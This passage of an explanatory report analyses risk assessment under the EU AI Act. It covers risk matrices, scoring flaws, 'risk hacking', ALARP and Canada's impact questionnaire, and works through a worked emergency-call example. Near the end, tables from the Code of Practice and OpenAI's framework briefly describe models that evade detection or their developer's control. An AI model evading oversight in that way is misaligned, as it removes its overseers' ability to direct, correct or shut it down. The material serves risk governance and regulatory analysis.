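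Vatanpour and colleagues used their blood data to check how much this matters in practice. Severe infections were rarer (correlation −0.81), so the conditions for Cox's problem were present. Yet their matrix put none of the 12 real infections in the wrong category relative to the others. A reversal appeared only after they added four invented infections to fill a gap in the data. This is mildly reassuring, but all 12 infections fell into the two lowest of four categories, and the researchers had chosen the severity values themselves.

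### Why scores should not be multiplied

Many teams number the levels of severity and probability, then multiply the numbers. The best-known example is FMEA's risk priority number, the product of the scores for severity, occurrence and detection.

These scores are ordinal (they show only an order), so a team could replace them with any other numbers in the same order. Suppose one fault has high severity and low probability, and another is medium on both. If low, medium and high are scored 1, 2 and 3, the first fault scores 3 × 1 = 3 and the second 2 × 2 = 4. If they are scored 1, 2 and 5, the first scores 5 × 1 = 5 and the second still scores 4. The ranking has reversed only because the team chose different numbers.

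Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe further oddities in the risk priority number. It runs from 1 to 1,000, but only 120 of these values can occur, and the second-highest is 900. A severity score of 3 with two other scores of 8 gives 192, as does a severity score of 8 with other scores of 3 and 8. One more point of severity adds 64 to the first and 24 to the second, so the extra point counts for less when the harm is already severe.

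Very different faults can also get the same number. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) compares a fault that threatens someone's life but is easy to detect (10 × 6 × 2) with one whose effects customers would barely notice but that is very hard to detect (2 × 6 × 10). Both score 120. The two risks might be similar if workers nearly always caught the first fault in time, but the equal scores are not evidence of that.

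The car industry did much to spread the risk priority number, but in 2019 American and German industry bodies published a joint handbook that replaced it with a table of "action priorities" (AIAG 2019). The table gives most weight to severity and least to detection. It assigns high priority to the life-threatening fault in Barsalou's example and low priority to the trivial one. The table avoids the false arithmetic, but its designers still had to judge how much each factor should count.

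There is one sound way to do arithmetic with levels. If each level is ten times the one below it, the scores are logarithms, and a team can *add* them:

$$\log(P \times s) = \log P + \log s$$

The International Maritime Organization's matrix for shipping works this way. Suppose one danger scores 5 for probability and 1 for severity, and another scores 3 for both. Both add up to 6, which is right, because the first is 100 times more probable and the second is 100 times more severe. A team that multiplied the scores would get 5 and 9 and think that the second was much worse. But a provider can add scores only if it can defend treating each step as a tenfold increase. That is possible for the number of people injured, but hardly for the step from a "medium" to a "high" interference with privacy.

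### What defenders of matrices reply

Few defenders dispute the mathematics; they mostly say that matrices have a more modest purpose. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, argues that a matrix directs decision-makers to the biggest risks and prompts robust discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. Talbot also points out that Cox recommended using matrices cautiously rather than abandoning them, and says the consequence table in Cox's article was a poor example of its kind.

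Vatanpour and colleagues similarly conclude that matrices are worth keeping as long as the results inform decisions without determining them. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends using a matrix for a first, rough sorting of risks, after which analysts examine the serious ones in more detail. The Ministry warns against using a matrix to check whether a system meets a numerical target.

Critics such as Krisper would replace matrices with ranges of real quantities. If the provider of the call-ranking system knows only that dispatchers correct between half and nine-tenths of the errors, it can calculate that between 1.6 and eight people a year will die or suffer permanent injury. This range is much more informative than a rating of "medium", and it shows that the provider should find out more about the dispatchers. The method works well for deaths and injuries, but for most rights there is no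 quantity to put a range on.

It is also uncertain whether matrices are as easy to understand as they are supposed to be. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 2,699 people, in which a matrix was not always better than a short text. People understood matrices better when the axis labels showed how fast the scale rises, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. Sutherland and colleagues also note that most critics have attacked matrices with numerical axes, and that there is little research on purely verbal ones, which a provider would probably use for rights.

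Defenders of the risk matrix are right that it works for the first sorting, which is meant to separate fatal misrankings from typing errors on a screen. But it doesn't give a provider a good way to choose between two risks in neighbouring cells when there is money to fix only one. That choice requires the underlying severity and probability figures, so the provider should write them next to the cell.

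### Severity first

In severity-first screening, the provider sets a threshold for severity, drops every harm below it, and estimates probabilities only for the rest. In the emergency-call example, it might set the threshold at "serious" on ISO's five-level scale. It would then estimate the probability of death, permanent injury and extra surgery, but not of an extra half hour of pain. Gasiola and colleagues argue that this approach is practical because estimating probabilities takes a lot of work, which is better reserved for the most severe harms.

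Screening by probability first gives different results from screening by severity first, even if a team applies the same expected-harm test to whatever remains. Severity-first screening removes mild harms, however common, while probability-first screening removes unlikely harms, however grave. For a system that could kill people, missing a grave harm is usually the worse mistake.

The first mistake can still be serious if mild harms accumulate. Gasiola and colleagues make this point about social media posts that each slightly affect a user's mental health. The provider therefore has to grade the cumulative harm over a long period of use before applying the threshold.

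Gasiola and colleagues also argue that the AI Act itself implies a severity-first approach. They point out that Article 5 bans police use of real-time facial recognition and similar systems in public places, with some exceptions, regardless of how probable any harm is. Where Article 5 does mention probability, as in the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, they treat it as a second step. They read Annex III as a list of uses selected for their severe effects. Article 6(3) can then exempt a listed system if interferences turn out to be improbable.

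Article 5 gives this argument some support, but less than it seems to. Gasiola and colleagues say that expected harm can't explain the bans, because a very severe but very improbable harm would have a low expected value. But real-time facial recognition interferes with privacy routinely, because it scans everyone who walks past. Its expected harm could therefore be high as well, and lawmakers might have banned it under either rule.

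The ban on exploiting vulnerable people applies if a system causes significant harm or is "reasonably likely" to do so. This wording sets separate thresholds for severity and probability, and the ban applies only if a system meets both.

Severity also can't explain all of the exceptions. Employers may not use AI to recognise their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The intrusion is the same either way; only the purpose differs. Gasiola and colleagues accept that severity isn't enough, and combine severity-first screening with a *balancing analysis*. This weighs the expected harm against the benefits of the system's purpose, and the reduction in harm from regulation against the costs of regulation.

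Article 6(3) only loosely fits their reading. A system that is unlikely to cause harm could count as posing no significant risk, but the four conditions for the exemption concern the kind of task the system performs, so a provider can meet one without estimating a probability. A system that profiles people cannot be exempt, even if it is unlikely to cause harm. At most, the conditions are a rough substitute for probability, because an error is less likely to hurt somebody if the system has little influence on the decision.

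The Act does not reduce everything to expected harm, and lawmakers seem to have chosen the high-risk uses largely by how much is at stake. This is weak evidence of how a provider should do its own analysis under Article 9, which doesn't prescribe whether to assess severity or probability first. The better argument for starting with severity is practical. The provider can begin before it has any data, and it won't overlook a possible death because somebody guessed a low probability.

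Assessors can also evaluate risks to rights without scores. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* proposes a "what-if" analysis, in which the assessor divides a general use, such as law enforcement, into specific ones, such as facial recognition or the evaluation of evidence. For each specific use, the assessor asks which legal duties the system could breach and which rights it would promote or weaken, and settles conflicts by proportionality. This avoids false precision, but an assessor who finds ten possible violations still needs some idea of how often each would happen to decide which to address first.

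### Harms that nobody has observed

The probability of a harm is hardest to estimate when the harm has not happened yet. Suppose the provider of the call-ranking system runs a trial with 1,000 life-threatening calls, and nobody dies or suffers permanent injury because of a wrong ranking. At the true rate of one in 2,000, about 61% of trials this size would include no such harm.

The simplest estimate is zero divided by 1,000, which is zero, so a provider that used it would conclude that there was no risk. Gasiola and colleagues point out that this gives providers a reason to collect as little data as possible, because collecting less data makes them less likely to find harm.

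A more cautious provider would use an *upper confidence bound*. It asks how high the true probability $p$ could be before a trial with no harm became implausible, usually meaning a chance of less than 5%:

$$(1-p)^{n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With 1,000 calls, the bound is 0.3%, or 24 people a year among the 8,000 with life-threatening calls. With 100 calls, it would be 3%, or about 240 people. A provider that has to report the upper bound therefore has a reason to test more. To show that the rate is no higher than one in 2,000, it would need about 6,000 life-threatening calls without any such harm, which is as many as the service handles in nine months.

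A *Bayesian* estimate combines the data with an initial belief. If the provider starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, the trial gives an estimate of about one in 1,000, or eight people a year. If the provider instead starts with good evidence from a similar system, the estimate could be much closer to the truth, or further from it if the other system was safer. So the same trial can give a figure of zero, eight or 24 people a year, while the true figure in the example is four.

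The provider can often estimate the probability of a harm better by breaking it into steps that happen more often than the harm itself. In 1,000 life-threatening calls, the system would rank about 12 too low, which is enough to estimate the error rate at between roughly 0.6% and 2.1%. The provider could measure in a mock control room how often dispatchers fail to correct these errors, ask doctors how often the resulting delay leads to death or permanent injury, and multiply the three figures. The result depends on several assumptions, but the provider can check each of them separately.

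None of this helps much with events that have no record and no familiar steps. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of somebody using an AI system to create a biological weapon. For such events, the provider has to rely on expert judgement. It can get better judgements by asking several experts separately, so that they don't just follow the most senior one, and by asking for a range with reasons instead of a single number. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that also tests the experts on questions with known answers and gives more weight to those who do well.

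Experts' estimates of how often failures happen can differ widely from incident records, even when the experts know the work. Shebl and colleagues asked two hospital teams to score possible failures in the use of two antibiotics and compared the scores with three years of incident reports. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while staff who had reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. Hospital staff don't report every mistake, so the teams may have been more accurate than the comparison suggests. But the teams and the reporting staff worked at the same hospitals, and their estimates for everyday errors still differed by a factor of about 12. We shouldn't expect closer agreement about events that have never happened.

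### Risk hacking

Each of these choices gives a provider room to pick the answer it wants. Gasiola and colleagues call this *risk hacking*: choosing whichever definition or measurement makes the risk look lowest. The provider of the call-ranking system could do it without stating a single false number:

| Choice | Flattering version | Unflattering version |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 1 in 50,000 calls | 98% chance every year |
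| Group | 1 in 2,000 life-threatening calls | 1 in 800 for callers with limited command of the language |
| Entries in the risk file | Four hazards with one victim a year each | One hazard with four victims a year |
| No deaths or permanent injuries in 1,000 test calls | 0 victims a year | Up to 24 victims a year |

The third row shows what the UK Ministry of Defence calls "accident splitting". A team could do it by listing missed words, wrong language, background noise and bad connections as separate hazards. Each might then fall into a lower cell of the matrix, even though the same four people are harmed. Engineers have good reasons to list causes separately when they want to repair them, but the provider has to add the entries together again before it judges the risk.

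Risk hacking can be unintentional. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that experts who know the matrix's layout may, consciously or not, favour estimates that attract less scrutiny from managers. One precaution is to have the experts estimate probabilities before they see the matrix.

Gasiola and colleagues worry most about classification, where a provider could use a low estimate to escape the high-risk category. A provider would probably have more success describing its system's task as "preparatory" than adjusting a probability. The numbers matter more under Article 9, where the provider estimates its system's risks itself, with no fixed formula to follow.

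Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, since none is right for every purpose. A provider could still choose which interpretations to show, so a standard would do better to name them. Before testing the system, the provider could also put in writing which event and groups the estimates cover and how it will treat zero results. Article 9 already requires it to set its test metrics and thresholds in advance, and these choices could go in the same document. An authority that receives only a figure such as "1 in 50,000" can ask how many people would be affected each year and who they are.

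## How does a risk level decide what must be done?

After estimating a risk, a provider must decide whether to change the system and when to stop changing it. The AI Act puts the possible measures in an order, but it has no table that matches levels of risk with safeguards. The provider must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and lawyers disagree about what "acceptable" means. Canadian federal officials have less to judge, because they fill in a questionnaire whose score determines the safeguards.

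### Design first, warnings last

Under Article 9(5), providers must first reduce risks through design, then add controls, then inform and train deployers. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022), which analyses the Commission's first draft, compares this order to the "three-step method" in Guide 51: inherently safe design, protective devices, and information for users. A saw maker, for example, would look for a blade that can't cut fingers, then fit a guard, and only then print a warning.

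Schuett's example for AI is a language model that produces toxic language. The provider first fine-tunes the model, training it further on selected examples. If that isn't enough, the provider adds a filter that catches toxic output. It also informs users and, where appropriate, trains them.

For the call-ranking system, the measures might look like this:

| Kind of measure | Example | When it works |
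|---|---|---|
| Design | Retrain the model on more accented speech | On every call, if the new recordings resemble real ones |
| Design | Rank a call as urgent when the model is in doubt | On every call, if the service can handle more urgent calls |
| Control | Flag rankings that rely on a poor transcript | When a dispatcher has time to look |
| Information | Tell dispatchers which callers the system ranks too low most often | When a dispatcher remembers this at three in the morning |

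Warnings come last because they depend most on people. If 80% of dispatchers read the warning, 70% of those remember it during a call and half of those have time to act on it, the warning makes a difference in only 28% of cases. Warnings are also usually the cheapest measure, so a provider free to choose would often rely on them alone.

A further reason is that many AI systems put someone other than the warning's reader at risk. In the control room, the dispatcher reads the warning but the caller bears the risk, whereas the person who reads the warning on a saw is the one who could lose a finger.

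Controls that rely on human review have some of the same weaknesses. The EDPS (2026), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, notes in a checklist that how well human oversight works depends significantly on its design and on how it is carried out in practice. It recommends more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high. A provider that relies on a dispatcher seeing every ranking therefore has to find out how many errors dispatchers actually correct. Under Article 9(5), it must also consider the training and experience it can expect them to have.

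### The risk that remains

After adopting a measure, the provider estimates the risk again. The risk that remains is the *residual risk*. In Schuett's account, the provider repeats this until the residual risk is acceptable, and if it cannot achieve that, it has to stop developing and deploying the system. Article 9 does not say so explicitly, but Schuett considers it the logical consequence. A provider should go through the process at least twice, once during development and once before release.

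The provider has to judge the residual risk of each hazard and of the system as a whole. Suppose it finds 12 hazards and sets a limit for each of one death or permanent injury every two years. All 12 could stay within that limit, and the system could still cause six deaths or permanent injuries a year.

The overall judgement also matters because a measure against one hazard can make another worse. For example, a provider that collects more recordings of distressed callers to make the model fairer can increase the risk to those callers' privacy. Article 9(4) requires providers to consider how the measures they take to comply with the Act's requirements affect one another.

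### Limits set in advance

A provider needs criteria for judging whether a residual risk is acceptable. The draft standard prEN 18228 lets the provider decide how much risk is acceptable but requires its *risk acceptability criteria* to be objective. It makes management responsible for the policy for setting them, and it has separate procedures for individual risks and for the overall risk. An annex covers the evidence behind the criteria. CEN-CENELEC define objective evidence as data that support the existence or truth of something, so the fact that a provider's experts felt comfortable with a risk would presumably not be enough.

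The provider of the call-ranking system might set two limits:

- The system ranks too low at most 1% of life-threatening calls from any language group.
- On average, its low rankings lead to at most two deaths or permanent injuries a year.

Both numbers are invented, and a real provider would have to justify them. It could test its system against the 1% limit before release, as Article 9(8) requires for metrics and thresholds. The limit of two a year is harder to test because meeting it also depends on dispatchers and ambulances.

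Even the 1% limit is incomplete until the provider says how it will allow for chance. If the true error rate for a group is 0.5%, a test on 1,000 life-threatening calls will produce about five errors. That is half the limit, but at the usual 95% confidence level it is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.05%, so a provider that wanted to be reasonably sure the limit was met would have to fail the system. Ten errors in 2,000 calls would lower the upper bound to about 0.85%, and the system would pass. The ambulance service receives only 800 such calls a year from people with limited command of the language, so the provider would need two and a half years of them, or recordings from several services.

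The provider should set the limits before it sees the results. The draft that Schuett analysed used the phrase "preliminarily defined" metrics, and Schuett suggested that lawmakers chose this wording because providers would have to work under uncertainty. The final Act uses "prior defined", which makes it harder to argue that the limits were only provisional.

### Three readings of "acceptable"

Schuett follows Guide 51, in which acceptable risk depends on the current values of society. Schuett adds that, given the Act's purpose, those values require a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers may also want to consider their own *risk appetite*, the amount and type of risk they are willing to take.

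Risk appetite makes sense when a company risks its own money, but it is a poor reason for exposing callers to danger, so a provider should use it only to set stricter limits than society would set. Schuett also acknowledges that nobody has settled how fair a system must be, or how much privacy to give up for fairness. Until standards are more specific, providers have to use their own definitions or borrow other people's.

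The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argue that this requirement was unworkable because a provider can always add one more measure.

They point to medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to the risk management standard for devices because it let manufacturers take costs into account. ISO and the Commission then clarified that manufacturers selling in Europe had to reduce all risks as far as possible, without "room for economic considerations". The organisations that certify devices said they were unsure how much reduction was enough. Some consultants told manufacturers to keep analysing costs but to put the analysis in a separate document.

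In practice, manufacturers could show that they had done enough by following the *state of the art*. According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, this means roughly good current industry practice. They doubt that it is a principled limit. In January 2023, for example, Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it would accept, to keep up with OpenAI. If large companies set the state of the art, their commercial decisions can change what counts as acceptable for everybody.

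Fraser and Bello y Villarino would rather have providers reduce risks as far as is reasonable, by openly weighing four factors from the law of negligence: how likely the harm is, how severe it is, what a precaution costs, and how much the precaution reduces the usefulness of the activity. A speed limit of 5 km/h would prevent most road deaths, but hardly anybody wants one because it would make cars almost useless.

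The comparison should favour safety. Fraser and Bello y Villarino recommend considering the British rule that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under this rule, a company may skip a precaution only if the burden of taking it is *grossly disproportionate* to the risk, and some regulators require a larger disproportion for larger risks. Weighing benefits can also count against a system. If the system is of little use, its remaining risk may be too high even after its maker has done everything possible to reduce it.

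The strongest objection is that a company benefits from judging precautions too expensive. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept this. They also doubt that standards bodies, which industry insiders dominate, have the legitimacy to decide how much risk to people's rights is acceptable. They want regulators to issue guidance and affected people to have a say.

Lawmakers took up only some of this. The final Act replaces "as far as possible" with the European Parliament's wording, "as far as technically feasible". It also limits Article 9 to risks that providers can "reasonably" reduce, and calls for "appropriate and targeted" measures. But lawmakers left out Parliament's proposals that providers judge risks "reasonably", weigh measures against the system's benefits and, when relevant, involve outside experts and stakeholders. Lawyers can therefore cite "technically feasible" to argue that costs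 should be ignored, or "reasonably" and "appropriate" to argue that they should count.

In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) reads the final text as a version of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), under which providers must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. This rule is workable, but the Act never mentions gross disproportion. Teichmann also treats "as far as possible", a phrase that still appears in Article 15, as equivalent to ALARP, although the Commission rejected that interpretation for medical devices.

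**Limits that no benefit can outweigh.** Teichmann argues that providers cannot weigh every risk against cost. Bias left in a system would probably be unacceptable if it produces systematic discrimination, because that conflicts with the right to non-discrimination. The ALARP model also has a top zone for risks that are intolerable whatever the cost, and Teichmann places the practices banned by Article 5 there.

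Elsewhere, Teichmann says that if the provider has done everything technically feasible, some bias may be tolerable until somebody finds a way to remove it. The two statements are more compatible than they seem, because a disadvantage to one group is lawful only while it is necessary, and it stops being necessary once a better method exists. So if a rival's system misranked only 1% of calls from every group, a provider would struggle to keep defending a 3% error rate for one group.

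The choice of reading can decide whether a provider must pay for a safeguard. Suppose a second speech model, which listens to every call independently, would cost €6 million a year and prevent one death or permanent injury a year. Suppose also that the provider values preventing such a harm at €3 million, and that a burden is grossly disproportionate if it exceeds three times the benefit. (All of these figures are invented.)

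| Reading | Must the provider add the second model? |
|---|---|
| As far as technically feasible, whatever the cost | Yes, because it works |
| Ordinary cost-benefit analysis | No, because €6 million is more than €3 million |
| ALARP | Yes, because €6 million is less than €9 million |
| Limits that no benefit can outweigh | Yes, if the system would otherwise discriminate unlawfully |

ALARP combined with a few absolute limits is probably the best reading. It gives weight to the word "reasonably" without letting a provider save money at the expense of one group's rights. But the provider will choose the factor of three until the Commission or a standard sets it.

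### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system to make or support administrative decisions. The assessment gives the system one of four levels, each with a fixed set of safeguards.

The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers add up to a raw score of at most 169 points, and the mitigation answers to at most 77. If a department gets at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise it leaves the raw score unchanged. The department then divides the result by 169 to find the level.

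The table combines the current score ranges with safeguards from the April 2023 text of the Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive was amended in June 2025, according to the government's *Progress on AI in government*, so some details may have changed.

| Level | Score | Final decision | Outside review | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | The system may decide alone | None | None |
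| II (moderate) | 26–50% | The system may decide alone | At least one expert | None |
| III (high) | 51–75% | A human decides | At least one expert | The department's most senior official |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | A human decides | At least two experts | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Take the system that wrongly flagged a welfare claimant for fraud, and imagine that a Canadian federal department wants to use it. Its officials might give these answers:

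| Risk area | Score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 14 | 22 |
| System | 10 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 5 | 8 |
| Impact | 30 | 52 |
| Data | 27 | 55 |
| **Raw score** | **95** | **169** |

The department also gets 60 of the 77 mitigation points. This is 78%, just short of the 80% it needs, so it deducts nothing:

$$\frac{95}{169} \approx 56\% \quad \text{(Level III)}$$

A caseworker therefore has to make the final decision about each claimant, and the department's most senior official has to approve the system. Now suppose that the department improves its audit trail and gains two more mitigation points. With 62 of 77 it has passed 80%, and the score becomes

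$$\frac{95 \times 0.85}{169} \approx 48\% \quad \text{(Level II)}$$

Because record-keeping has improved, the 2023 rules would now allow the system to stop people's benefits without a caseworker or senior approval. A wrongly flagged claimant would lose as much money as before, but she would no longer have the safeguard most likely to help her.

Any set of levels has sharp boundaries, but the weights are a separate problem. Questions about data can add up to 55 points, while questions about the impact on people and the environment can add at most 52. An AI system with the worst possible answers on impact and no points for anything else would score 31%, which is only Level II.

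The instructions also tell officials to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But for risk questions it can understate the risk, so a department that has never checked whether its system works worse for some groups can get a lower risk score than one that has checked and found a problem.

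The tool still has strengths that Article 9 lacks. Every department answers the same questions and publishes the result, so outsiders can see why a system needed few safeguards and dispute the answers. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that helps process employment insurance claims give a raw score of 30 and Level I, under an older version of the questionnaire. The department therefore needed no peer review and did not have to notify claimants. Under the AI Act, the provider's risk file normally goes to the authorities, not to the public.

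Canada's risk levels determine the procedure a department must follow, but not how well the system must perform. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a parliamentary committee that people who had to apply it were looking for "the bar that they'd need to meet", and that nobody had developed one (testimony published by openparliament.ca). A Level III system needs an outside expert's review, but the expert can't determine from the level whether a 3% error rate is too high.

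### Which changes would make the emergency-call system acceptable?

The provider of the call-ranking system can change the design in two promising ways. It can retrain the model on accented speech until the system ranks only 1% of life-threatening calls from each group too low. It can also use a more cautious threshold, so that the system ranks more doubtful calls as urgent. Suppose the new threshold halves the errors for both groups.

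| Yearly average | Now | Retraining only | Cautious threshold only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked too low, callers with limited command of the language | 24 (3%) | 8 (1%) | 12 (1.5%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Ranked too low, other callers | 72 (1%) | 72 (1%) | 36 (0.5%) | 36 (0.5%) |
| Ranked too low, all callers | 96 | 80 | 48 | 40 |
| Dispatchers don't correct | 24 | 20 | 12 | 10 |
| **Deaths or permanent injuries** | **4** | **3.3** | **2** | **1.7** |

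Retraining removes the inequality but little of the danger to life. The risk for callers with limited command of the language falls from one in 800 to one in 2,400, the same as for everyone else. But they make only a tenth of the life-threatening calls, so the total number of deaths and permanent injuries falls only from 4 to about 3.3. The cautious threshold alone would prevent three times as many as retraining does, but callers with limited command of the language would still face three times the risk of other callers.

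A provider that looked only at total deaths would choose to change the threshold, and one that looked only at discrimination would choose retraining. Making both changes meets the two limits that the provider set earlier, but neither change does so alone. With retraining alone, there would be more than two deaths or permanent injuries a year, and with the threshold change alone, the rate for one group would exceed 1%.

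The cautious threshold also causes more false alarms. The system handles 192,000 calls a year that are not life-threatening. If the threshold raises the share of these wrongly ranked as urgent from 5% to 8%, dispatchers will see 5,760 more false alarms a year, or about 16 a day. Some will take an ambulance that somebody else needs. After retraining, the threshold prevents about 1.7 deaths or permanent injuries a year, so it would do more harm than good if more than one in about 3,500 of the extra false alarms led to such a harm elsewhere. The provider would have to check this in a trial or a simulation, because the table covers only the harm from calls that the system ranks too low.

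The same trade-off shows why "as far as technically feasible" can't be taken quite literally. It is technically feasible to lower the threshold until the system ranks every call as urgent. No call would then be ranked too low, but the ranking would be useless to dispatchers.

The provider should add controls next. If it flagged the rankings that rely on poor transcripts, and dispatchers then corrected 85% of the errors instead of 75%, the expected number of deaths or permanent injuries would fall from 1.7 to 1 a year. But dispatchers may check less carefully once they notice the system makes fewer mistakes. If they corrected only half of the remaining 40 errors, 20 would stay uncorrected, and the expected number of deaths or permanent injuries would return to 3.3 a year. The provider must therefore keep measuring the correction rate after release. It should also tell the ambulance service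 what the figures assume, and train dispatchers to question a low ranking.

Even if deaths and permanent injuries average 1.7 a year, nearly one year in four would have three or more by chance alone. A provider that had promised "no more than two in any year" would regularly break that promise even if the underlying risk stayed the same. The provider should state the limit as a long-run average and decide in advance how many cases in one year would lead it to investigate.

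## What changes for general-purpose models?

The provider of a call-ranking system knows what its system is for, so it can ask what happens when the system does that job badly. A large language model has no single intended purpose for its developer to start from. People use the same model to write software, summarise medical records and sort job applications, and they will keep finding new uses, so the developer has no complete list to check.

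Developers therefore mostly begin with what the model can do. They test for a dangerous ability, such as finding security flaws, and work out how someone could use it to cause harm. The AI Act also looks at capabilities. It puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers whose models have *systemic risk*, and it presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires these developers to assess and reduce those risks.

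A risk is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products that other companies build on those models.

### The Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote a voluntary code that fills in the details, and the EU published it in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

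Companies that don't sign the Code still have to comply with the Act another way. Lawyers disagree about how much protection signing gives. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) says that companies following the Code benefit from a presumption of conformity. The European Parliament's research service says that only harmonised standards can provide one, and the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

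These duties are already enforceable, unlike those for high-risk systems. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, Uuk reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

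### Two ways to identify a systemic risk

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the part of the Code on systemic risk. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow that part.

A developer that follows the chapter identifies risks in two ways, one of which is an open search. The developer lists risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health and threats to free expression. The developer then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic. A risk is more likely to qualify if it grows with the model's abilities or number of users, takes effect quickly, triggers other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people do disproportionate damage.

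The other way requires no search, because the Code names four *specified systemic risks* that every developer must assess:

| Specified risk | What the developer has to consider |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | The model makes it easier to attack people with such weapons, or makes an attack or accident worse |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model |
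| Cyber offence | The model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on power grids |
| Harmful manipulation | Somebody uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers |

For each identified risk, the developer writes *risk scenarios*. For example, a criminal gang with little expertise might use the model to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital then loses access to its records, and patients die because doctors have to postpone treatment. The developer can test the first step on the model, but needs information from elsewhere for the rest, such as past attacks and interviews with hospital staff.

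The developer then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It may use numbers, words or a risk matrix, with all the weaknesses of matrices. The probability is especially hard to estimate because it depends on people the developer has never met, and some of them would attack the hospital without AI. What matters is how much the model adds. Suppose 200 gangs try such an attack every year, and the model raises each one's chance of success from 1% to 4% (these figures are invented):

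$$200 \times (0.04 - 0.01) = 6 \text{ more successful attacks a year}$$

The answer depends heavily on what a model is compared with. Suppose the increase from 1% to 4% came from six successive models, each adding half a percentage point. A developer that compared each model with the previous one would find only one more successful attack a year each time, and could call every increase small even though the number of successful attacks had quadrupled. OpenAI avoids this problem for biological and chemical weapons by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021.

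### Tiers and the decision to release

A developer that follows the Code sorts its models into *risk tiers*, which are levels of dangerous capability. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. For risks other than the four specified ones, the developer may use other criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the Code and Californian law, has three tiers for most of the specified risks:

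| Tier | Cyber offence | Biological and chemical weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers what people can find publicly, or helps with known methods of attack | Adds little to a search engine, or helps experts slightly | Completes multi-step tasks below expert level |
| 2 | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Gives novices meaningful help with known threats | Works about as well as an expert and can reliably evade detection |
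| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat itself using laboratory equipment | Outperforms the best experts, and nobody can reliably tell whether it is evading control |

The developer decides which safeguards each tier needs, then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each risk and overall. A model that reaches a tier may therefore still be acceptable. The developer must leave a safety margin, because testers may miss some of what a model can do and users may get around the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and assess it again.

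As under Article 9, the company sets its own limit on acceptable risk. But the Code explicitly forbids a signatory to proceed while the risk is unacceptable, a prohibition that lawyers have to infer from Article 9.

OpenAI's framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That could well be right, since an influence campaign is easier to recognise from thousands of accounts than from one test conversation. But the Code requires tiers for the four risks it specifies, including harmful manipulation. Unless OpenAI has given the AI Office more than it has published, its framework doesn't seem to meet this requirement.

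### How large is a catastrophe?

The Code sets no number of deaths at which a risk becomes systemic, but American lawmakers and some developers do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. New York's legislature originally set the threshold at 100 people in its RAISE Act, but amendments later closely aligned the Act with California's law.

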